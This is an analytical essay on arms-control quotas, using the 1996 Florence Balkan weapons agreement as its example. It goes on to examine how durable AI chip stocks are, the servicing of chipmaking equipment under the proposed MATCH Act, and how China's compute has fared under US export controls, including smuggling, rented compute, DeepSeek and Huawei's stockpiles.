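The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in December 1995 included a plan to limit heavy weapons. The parties had 180 days to agree on numbers, and if they failed, a default formula would apply. The formula, published in OHR's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization*, used the holdings of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) as the baseline. Yugoslavia could keep 75% of that amount, and Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30%, a 5:2:2 ratio that roughly matched their populations. Within Bosnia, the federation of Bosniacs and Croats would get two-thirds of the quota and the Bosnian Serbs one-third.

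The parties signed an agreement in Florence in June 1996 with ceilings in exactly these ratios. The Arms Control Association's *Parties Complete Weapons Reductions Under Balkan Arms Control Accord* compares the ceilings with outside estimates of what each party had in 1995, since the official figures were secret:

| | Yugoslavia | Croatia | Bosniac–Croat federation | Bosnian Serbs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
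| Tanks | 1,300 → 1,025 | 400 → 410 | 135 → 273 | 330 → 137 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 1,000 → 850 | 300 → 340 | 80 → 227 | 400 → 113 |
| Artillery | 4,000 → 3,750 | 1,700 → 1,500 | 1,500 → 1,000 | 1,600 → 500 |
| Combat aircraft | 280 → 155 | 20 → 62 | 0 → 41 | 40 → 21 |
| Attack helicopters | 110 → 53 | 30 → 21 | 12 → 14 | 30 → 7 |

The Bosnian Serbs, whose lead the embargo had preserved during the war, had to give up more than half of their tanks and over two-thirds of their artillery. By these estimates, they had 2.4 times as many tanks as the federation, but the agreement allowed the federation twice as many tanks as the Bosnian Serbs. The federation could also buy weapons to reach its ceilings, and an American-led programme gave it $250 million worth, including 45 tanks and 80 armoured personnel carriers.

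The reversal is less complete if Serbia would have helped the Bosnian Serbs in a new war. Before the agreement, Serbia and the Bosnian Serbs together had about 12 tanks for every federation tank. Afterwards, they could have a little over four. The American official responsible for military stabilisation in the region argued that the Bosnian Serbs still had the advantage for this reason, and because the federation's troops lacked training.

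It isn't clear that the agreement cut Yugoslavia, the largest holder, the most. The Arms Control Association described its reductions as minimal, but the news agency Hina (1997) reported that Yugoslavia had destroyed 1,600 artillery pieces, more than six times the 250 that the estimates imply. The default formula set the ceiling at 75% of holdings, so Yugoslavia's ceiling of 3,750 implies that it held 5,000, which also suggests a bigger cut. Yugoslavia probably had far more guns than outsiders thought and gave up at least a quarter of them, but the Bosnian Serbs still lost a larger share of theirs.

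The number of weapons destroyed is a poor guide to which party lost out. By the 31 October 1997 deadline, the parties had removed 6,580 weapons and destroyed 6,455 of them, Jopp reports in *Regional Arms Control in Europe*. They exported, converted or displayed most of the others. Almost two-thirds of the total was in Bosnia, according to the OSCE's *Almost 6,600 weapons destroyed by parties in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, and Hina reported that the federation had destroyed the most. Much of what it destroyed was old artillery, some of which it was scrapping to make room for new American deliveries.

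The Bosnian Serbs tried to avoid destroying their share of weapons. The agreement let parties leave certain weapons out of the count, such as those for export or research, and the Bosnian Serbs used these exceptions for more than 1,000 weapons. This would have left them only 45 weapons to destroy in the first phase, compared with about 780 for the federation (Hartmann 1998, *Regional Arms Control in Europe*). In early 1997 the parties limited the main exceptions to 5% of each party's reported holdings, and the Bosnian Serbs soon declared almost 1,000 more weapons.

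The Bosnian Serbs probably would not have accepted such a cut, let alone carried it out, without outside pressure. NATO troops in Bosnia had their own data on weapons, which inspectors could compare with the official declarations, and the countries paying for reconstruction had made their aid conditional on compliance.

### Existing strength as the basis for quotas

The Washington treaty based its quotas mainly on existing strength, while the Florence agreement based them mainly on population. Quotas based on existing strength are easier to negotiate because no party has to accept a lower rank than it already has. They also reward whoever built first, which is the core of Pakistan's complaint.

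Under a quota of this kind, the definition of "existing" matters a great deal. Suppose the incumbent has 100 units, the newcomer has 50 and is halfway through building another 30, and a treaty lets each keep half of what it has.

| How the treaty treats unfinished units | Incumbent's quota | Newcomer's quota | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores them | 50 | 25 | 2:1 |
| Counts them by work completed | 50 | 32.5 | 1.5:1 |
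| Counts them in full | 50 | 40 | 1.25:1 |

Half-built data centres would raise the same problem if an AI treaty based its quotas on installed capacity. The newcomer also has a strong reason to build quickly before capacity is counted, because each extra unit it finishes earns it half a unit of quota for as long as the treaty lasts, even if the unit soon becomes obsolete.

The way a treaty sets quotas also affects how parties have reason to misreport their holdings. A party gains by exaggerating its stock if its quota is a share of that stock, while a party above a fixed limit gains by declaring less than it has, as the Bosnian Serbs did. The Florence formula mixed the two, because Yugoslavia's holdings set the ceilings for everyone. An exaggerated Yugoslav declaration would have raised the ceilings for Croatia and Bosnia as well as for Yugoslavia.

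Quotas based on existing strength can become harder to defend as the parties change. Japan came to see its quota, 60% of the American or British one, as an insult. It demanded equality in the 1930s and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty expired two years later, and all three countries went back to building battleships.

The Florence limits are still in force. Yugoslavia suspended its participation in 1999 while NATO was bombing it, but soon returned. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that Yugoslavia could replace its war losses up to its ceilings once the UN lifted a new arms embargo. Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, reports that the parties have destroyed over 10,000 weapons since 1996 and that all of them now hold far fewer than the agreement allows. Their small military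 budgets may explain these low holdings better than the agreement does.

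## Does an AI chip behave like a reusable weapon or like ammunition?

An AI chip is much more like a reusable weapon than ammunition. Training or running a model on it takes time and electricity and causes some wear, but the chip can then be used again. If all supplies of new chips stopped, owners would probably keep most of their compute for several years.

Chips become outdated much faster than guns because chip makers sell so many new chips each year. How much this hurts an owner depends on who can still buy the new ones. Unlike chips, the machines that make them need constant servicing.

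### What a training run uses up

In 2024 Meta described how it had trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on up to 16,384 H100s. Over one 54-day stretch, that many chips provide about 21 million chip-hours. At 700 watts each, they use up to 15 gigawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling and other equipment. After the training, Meta could use the same chips to train another model.

Unlike ammunition, chip-hours can't be saved for later. A company that leaves a cluster idle for a month loses that month of computing.

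The amount of calculation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. If 100,000 of them achieve 40% of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days and 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year. The owner of a fixed stock of chips can therefore train a larger model by training for longer, but few companies want to wait a year for a model while their competitors release several.

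A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy at almost no cost and run on other chips, usually far fewer than the training took. It will gradually become outdated, but its owner can update it with much smaller training runs.

### How often chips break

The best-known figures on failures in a large AI cluster come from the same Meta report, so they describe 2024 hardware. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed about 59% of them to GPU problems, including faulty memory. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training because engineers regularly saved the model's progress and could restart from the last save.

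That comes to roughly 250 GPU problems among 16,384 chips. If each had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 10% of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, since a restart or repair can fix many faults. But 54 days is too short to show what happens as chips age.

An older case shows that ageing can cause faults in many GPUs at once. Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, had 18,688 GPUs. A 2020 reliability study describes three rounds of repairs to them, two to the mechanical assemblies and one to the circuit boards. Titan might not have lasted nearly seven years if its operators had been unable to get parts.

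Neither case is good evidence about the newest systems, which pack dozens of chips into one liquid-cooled rack. A loss rate of 10% a year is a reasonable pessimistic guess for an owner who cannot get replacements. It would leave 73% of the chips after three years, 59% after five and 35% after ten.

The usual estimates of world compute don't settle the question, because they are based on sales. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) says that its AMD figures count chips the company has produced and sold, which are not necessarily running in a data centre.

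### The dispute over accounting lifetimes

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. At the $25,000 price Epoch AI uses for an H100, the annual cost is about $4,200 over six years or about $8,300 over three. A company that assumes a longer life therefore reports higher profits in the early years.

The big technology companies mostly depreciate their servers over five to six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Late that year the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic. He estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

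Burry's argument is about how long a chip stays worth its cost, not how long it works. A company that paid $25,000 for an H100 may never earn that back if rental prices collapse, but it should still keep using the chip as long as the income exceeds the running costs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an H100 costs 7 cents an hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server triple that to 21 cents, it is well below the roughly $2 an hour customers were paying for an H100 in late 2025.

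Rental evidence for older chips so far favours the longer lifetimes. The cloud company CoreWeave said in late 2025 that its A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were fully booked, and that it had rented out a batch of H100s again for within 5% of the original price. CoreWeave has an obvious interest in saying so. Anthropic's 2026 agreement to rent all of Colossus 1 is more convincing, because a leading AI developer was paying for a site that xAI had first filled with H100s in 2024. But these prices also reflect a shortage and could drop quickly if supply caught up with demand.

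Microsoft's cloud service has kept some chips much longer. It withdrew its machines with Nvidia's K80 in 2023 and those with the V100 in 2025, eight or nine years after the chips came out. Operators often retire equipment that still works because they want the space and electricity for something better. By Epoch AI's ratings, a data centre with 10 megawatts for its chips could run about 14,300 H100s. With the same power, A100s would provide the raw compute of about 7,900 H100s, and Google's TPU v6e chips would provide that of about 24,400.

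During a cutoff, owners couldn't buy better chips to replace their old ones, so they would probably keep the old ones running longer than they do in normal times.

### How quickly a working chip falls behind

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the compute added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total compute eventually grows at the same rate. At that point, chips bought more than three years earlier make up only about 6% of the world's compute (1/2.5³), even if all of them still work.

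The table gives the share for other ages, with and without failures.

| Chips bought more than | Share of total, no failures | Share of total, 10% fail each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year ago | 40% | 36% |
| 2 years ago | 16% | 13% |
| 3 years ago | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| 4 years ago | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 5 years ago | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Failures make little difference here. Nearly all of the decline comes from the growth of the total.

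Older chips' share of the world total has fallen faster than in the steady-growth calculation. The chips that Epoch AI lists for 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e. Two years later, at the end of 2025, they made up only about 8% of a world total of around 20 million, compared with 16% in the table. Sales grew unusually fast in between, and the list leaves out some makers' early chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of the TPUs it supplies to Google, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, more than the listed total for 2022 and 2023 combined.

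Growth may not continue at this pace. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, chips more than three years old would eventually make up 30% of the total.

Google had about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. If a rule had then stopped only Google from buying more, and the world's total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Google's share would fall to 10% after one year, 4% after two and 1.6% after three, even with all its chips still working. Under a worldwide halt on purchases, Google would keep its quarter. If 10% of everyone's chips failed each year, it would have about 3.6 million H100e left after three years, more than twice what the whole world bought in 2022 and 2023, according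 to Epoch's list.

The loss rate in the stock equation should include only the breakage of a party's own chips. Whether those chips fall behind depends on what rivals buy, so including their fall in market value would count the rivals' purchases twice.

Later buyers also get more compute for their money. According to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much raw compute as one spent on an H100 or H200. A newcomer that can still buy chips can therefore match an incumbent's old ones for less than the incumbent paid.

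### Old chips may age faster for AI agents

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that raw compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Chips installed by mid-2025 therefore made up 38% of raw compute a year later, but only 22% of agent capacity. If both rates lasted three years, chips from before that period would provide about 6% of raw compute and 1% of agent capacity.

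Agents need a lot of memory, and the newest chips have improved more in memory and in chip-to-chip connections than in arithmetic. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a GB300 has 288. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in 8-bit numbers, needs about 1,000 gigabytes. Holding the model therefore takes at least 13 H100s or four GB300s, and the agents' working memory requires additional space.

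The size of the difference is doubtful, though, because the GB300 delivered only about half its predicted output in Epoch's check. If all the new capacity fell short by that much and none of the old did, growth would have been 2.8-fold instead of 4.6-fold, hardly more than for raw compute. Older chips may also fall short of their predicted output, in which case the difference would be larger.

### Can owners keep chips running without the maker?

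An H100 contains no part that its owner has to replace on a schedule. The fans, pumps, power supplies and cables around it wear out, but many companies make those. A failed processor or memory stack is harder to replace without the maker. Owners of large clusters can take working parts from broken servers, as Iran's mechanics did with aircraft.

Software creates a slower kind of dependence. Programs for Nvidia GPUs rely on the company's CUDA software. In 2025, a new version of CUDA dropped support for several older GPU generations, including the V100, introduced eight years earlier. Owners could keep using earlier versions, but they would increasingly have to adapt new AI programs themselves and go without security fixes.

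AI chips seem to depend much less on resupply than an air force does. The owner of a standard H100 doesn't need Nvidia's permission to switch it on, so the chip would still work after Nvidia stopped all support. Future chips could have remote controls that change this.

A party that rents its compute is far more exposed to restrictions than one that owns its chips. If a government orders a cloud company to drop a customer, that customer can lose all the compute it rents from the company in a day, however new and reliable the chips are.

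### Machines that need constant servicing

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and a chip factory can't make advanced processors without one. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that China's leading factories use. Since 2019, the Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet light.

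Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. These are reusable capacity of an especially valuable kind, because they make more reusable capacity. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the fleet to be capable of printing millions of advanced processor dies in 2026 for Huawei's AI chips. (A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit.)

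Unlike chips, chipmaking machines need regular maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at the factories to calibrate equipment, do preventive maintenance and change parts. A DUV machine's laser, for example, eventually wears out and needs replacing. The US already bars its toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still allow their companies to do so.

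It is unclear how long the machines would last without this help. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect them all to be inoperable within a year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) predicts only that a year without maintenance would significantly degrade China's fleet of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type. In 2024 the Dutch government was reportedly planning to let some of ASML's servicing licences expire. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested then that SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, could lose its most advanced production within about a year. But Dutch servicing was still going on in 2026, so nobody has seen what a full cutoff would do.

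ChinaTalk argues that the factories would probably keep running. Most of the engineers who service the machines are locals, and Chinese factories could hire them directly, probably at higher salaries. Parts would be harder to get, but a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply replacement lasers, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. Chinese equipment for depositing and etching materials is already close to the standard needed for advanced chips, but Chinese lithography machines are not.

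The factories also have little spare capacity. To make advanced chips with DUV, they have to expose each wafer several times. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times put the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. At that yield a factory needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of good chips, so an hour of downtime on one machine hurts production more than the machine count would suggest.

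Even a very successful servicing ban would leave China with the chips it already has. Suppose a country has 200 units of compute, none of its chips fail, and its machines can make another 100 units a year. With normal servicing, it has 500 units after three years. If a ban reduces yearly output to 50, 25 and then 12.5 units, it has about 288. The machines' output has fallen by almost 90%, but the country still has more compute than when the ban began.

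### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would require a licence to service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, and the government's policy would be to refuse it. The restriction would also cover every facility of certain companies, including Huawei. The bill defines "servicing" to include repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely.

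The bill gives allied governments 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt similar rules. If they refuse, the United States would claim authority over their companies' machines on the grounds that the machines contain American technology. The Dutch government opposes the bill.

The bill's effect probably depends on whether it also cuts off parts. A ban that stopped ASML's engineers but let lasers through would be a nuisance for the factories, while one that also stopped the lasers could severely reduce their output. ChinaTalk finds it unclear whether laser suppliers such as Japan's Gigaphoton could keep delivering once ASML had withdrawn. The Senate text as introduced appears to leave less room for such deliveries. It would have the US bar exports to the listed factories of any item with even a trace of American content, if the supplier's own government hadn't done so. But ChinaTalk expects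 the administration to enforce no more than the minimum.

Long notice would weaken the bill, because factories could use it to stock up on parts and machines. To get the extra 90 days, officials would have to report what they were doing to prevent stockpiling and certify that the delay was in the national interest despite that risk.

Critics also think the ban could help China in the long run. They warn that Chinese chipmakers could take the machines apart and copy them, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A factory has less to lose by doing this once it can no longer get its machine serviced. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in their home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. However, copying a lithography machine is very difficult and might take longer than the old machines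 last.

The bill was not law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

### What an ageing stock of chips can still do

An owner that can't buy new chips can keep doing what it did before, at a pace that drops gradually as chips fail. It can run the models it has, adapt them to new tasks and train new ones as large as last year's. Better software may let it do more with the same chips. Many services also don't need the fastest hardware. In the summer of 2024, Amazon ran its shopping chatbot, Rufus, on 80,000 Trainium1 chips, according to You and colleagues. Each of those chips has about a fifth of an H100's raw compute.

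An old stock of chips is also adequate for a government that needs a fixed amount of computing, for example to translate intercepted messages or search satellite images. If 10,000 H100s can handle the work in 2026, they can handle the same amount in 2029, provided the owner has enough spares. The government would need more chips only if the task grew, perhaps because an opponent had started using AI to produce thousands of decoys.

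Competing with parties that are still buying is much harder. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 H100e, and only one of them can increase its stock 2.5-fold a year. After three years, that company has about 1.6 million. A training run that takes the other company a year takes it a little over three weeks. The company with the old chips could still match any single model by training for longer, but in that year its competitor could train about 15 such models, learning from each one.

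An old stock of chips probably falls behind first at running large numbers of agents. Customers can't wait months for a response the way an owner can wait for a training run, so the owner can't make up for slow chips by taking longer. It can instead serve fewer customers or use a smaller model. If the newest chips are as much better at this work as Epoch's index suggests, an owner could still train respectable models on its old chips long after it could no longer sell those models' services at a competitive price.

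## Have the chips China held before the controls protected it?

China has faced American limits on AI chips since 2022, so it is the best real test of whether existing chips protect their owner during a cutoff. China's early chips seem to have protected it very little. Chips that Chinese companies bought legally before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023 make up only about 8% of the compute those companies could use by 2026. The rest came later, from weaker chips that were still legal, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and data centres abroad. The early chips mattered more to a few companies, notably DeepSeek, than to the country as a whole.

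### Four years of changing rules

The first controls, in October 2022, restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. Until then, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100. The limits depended on both a chip's arithmetic speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100.

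The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, closed this loophole from 17 November 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. The 2023 rules also required a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The Chinese companies could still rent compute abroad from someone else.

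In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside an AI processor, to its export controls, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In April 2025 it restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

The biggest relaxation came in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government got 25% of the sales (Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The bureau would consider applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. China could receive at most half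 as many of a given chip as American customers had received, and the exporter had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay American orders.

By May the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but they held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In July an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

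Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). The halt may not last, because Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, was running the company again by 23 November (Estrada 2026, *With Jensen Huang back as CEO*).

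About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. That would be more compute than all the foreign chips China had previously bought legally. The figure may be too high, since $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. But American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips there have already passed the American controls, and Beijing's policy is keeping them from mainland companies.

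In early December 2026, the controls still blocked Nvidia's newest chips but formally allowed the H200. A 19 November rule had also begun to restrict renting chips.

### Where China's compute came from

ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that China had access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The table splits ChinaTalk's figure for legal imports into those before and after October 2023.

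| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports up to October 2023 | 217,500 | | 8% |
| Later legal imports | 245,000 | | 9% |
| All legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

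The 217,500 H100e include about 62,400 from A100s, 38,200 from A800s, 116,400 from H800s and a few hundred from an AMD chip. Only the A100s and the AMD chips, about 2% of China's total, date from before the first controls. Chinese companies bought the rest in the year when Nvidia could legally sell chips it had redesigned to get around those controls. Depending on where China's true total falls in ChinaTalk's range, all purchases up to October 2023 could make up between 5% and 12% of it.

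These early chips probably make up an even smaller share than 8% when the chips are used for running models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s in 2024 and 2025, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the unit measures arithmetic performance. But according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving a model to users. The 8% estimate also ignores chip failures, which would reduce the oldest stock most.

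A second ChinaTalk analyst made a separate estimate from the demands of Chinese AI models and also got about 2.8 million. The match gives the figure some support, but ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how many chips China smuggles or rents.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is three times China's total legal purchases up to October 2023, and even the bottom of the range exceeds them. If the top of the range is right, smugglers supplied most of the compute inside China.

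Public allegations of smuggling cover chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. About half of that comes from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Courts haven't yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But the count also leaves out any smuggling that went unnoticed. According to Epoch AI, trade records also conflict, with China recording $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 and Malaysia recording only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

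Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimates. One reason is that the H20 restriction of April 2025 sent buyers to the black market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips in the next three months. Tightening a control can therefore increase smuggling, though buyers may still get less than they would have bought legally.

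### The compute that Washington can still reach

Chinese companies' largest single source of compute is renting, mostly in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use rented compute for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

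The rule of November 2026 targets this compute. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100s. ByteDance's reported 36,000 GPUs in Malaysia would be nearly 50 times the threshold, even if each were no faster than an H100. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people, so ByteDance might be able to keep some of its capacity for TikTok.

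The rule also requires licences for many chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The chairmen of three House committees want Congress to go further and have asked for the annual defence bill to include a Remote Access Security Act (National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*).

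Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to operators that want to expand, but less so to those content with the chips they have. Nobody will know how much compute the rule removes until the deadline has passed.

Washington has treated owners more leniently. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on chips that need a licence because a data centre's parent company is Chinese. The guidance let genuine operators keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice".

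If China lost all its rented compute, its total would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e, and the chips from before October 2023 would make up 12% of what remained. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau has an interest in getting the rule changed, but his admission that it hurts a company like Tencent is still notable.

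### What early chips did for DeepSeek

DeepSeek gained more from buying chips before the controls than almost any other Chinese developer. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021 and used it to develop trading strategies. In 2023 High-Flyer set up DeepSeek to build general-purpose AI models.

Those A100s amount to about 3,200 H100e, a tiny fraction of China's compute. But in 2023 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr reported that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 GPUs. By then the controls were making it harder for a new company to build a cluster that large, so they probably protected High-Flyer from Chinese start-ups.

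However, DeepSeek didn't train its best-known models on the A100s. It trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Nvidia had created the H800 in response to the first controls, so the loophole in those controls contributed more directly to V3 than the chips DeepSeek held before them. For R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, DeepSeek has said it used A100s for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

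DeepSeek's 10,000 A100s might have been enough to train V3. The training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which the chips could perform in a month at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, though slow connections between them would probably have made the run longer. But the cluster couldn't keep DeepSeek near the frontier for long. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 H100s can finish in 90 days, would take the same A100s more than seven years.

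DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. According to The Indian Express, American officials and news reports have since claimed that DeepSeek trained models on banned Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100.

### How long Huawei's hoards last

Huawei has stockpiled parts as well as finished products. Each of its Ascend processors contains one or two dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei can't reuse these parts in another processor. Its stockpile of parts therefore shrinks with each processor it makes, although the finished processors can be used repeatedly.

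In September 2020, American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made its phone processors. Huawei had stockpiled processors during the months of warning, but by the third quarter of 2022 it had practically run out, according to the market research firm Counterpoint. Its phone business shrank drastically over those two years. In August 2023 Huawei launched a phone with an advanced processor from SMIC, its Chinese supplier, so the stockpile had covered about two of the nearly three years it needed to find a replacement.

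Huawei also obtained AI dies from TSMC, this time through an intermediary and despite the ban. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported, citing government sources, that Huawei had received more than 2 million of them. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million.

TSMC made enough Ascend dies to cast doubt on the label "Chinese-made". ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, with one die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, with two. Together they needed 1.9 million dies, and TSMC's could in principle have been enough for all of them. They probably weren't the only source, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies and some dies fail during assembly. Still, Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's total for Chinese chips, and a large part of that may come from chips with TSMC dies. In January 2025,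 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* introduced extra checks for factories that make advanced chips, which should make such a purchase harder to repeat.

Huawei may run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before it runs out of dies. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted exports, and expected the stock to run out around the end of 2025. The Ascends that ChinaTalk counts would have used about 7.6 million stacks, at four for each 910B and eight for each 910C. If both figures are right, the remaining 5.4 million could have supplied another 675,000 910Cs and lasted well into 2026. Neither date is certain because Huawei doesn't publish its inventories.

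Huawei's next step is to replace foreign memory with its own. In September 2025 it announced new Ascend chips, due from early 2026, with HBM it designed itself. How much of this memory Huawei can make is unclear. Epoch AI doesn't seem to expect it to make enough, since its forecasts for Huawei are much lower if the company can't get memory from abroad.

### Is the gap widening?

One reading of this record is that the controls work slowly, because early stocks and loopholes weakened their effect for a few years and the real shortage begins once these run out. The strongest evidence for this is Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American one.

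China's chip industry could grow and still fall further behind. If Nvidia's production grew 2.5-fold a year from 2026 to 2028, Huawei's could increase by more than half while dropping from 4% of Nvidia's to 1%.

Critics of the controls argue that they leak, deprive American companies of sales, and help China's chip industry grow by giving it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing's behaviour supports part of this argument. It discouraged purchases of H200s that Washington had approved, even though Chinese companies wanted more compute, because it wants to reduce its dependence on American technology.

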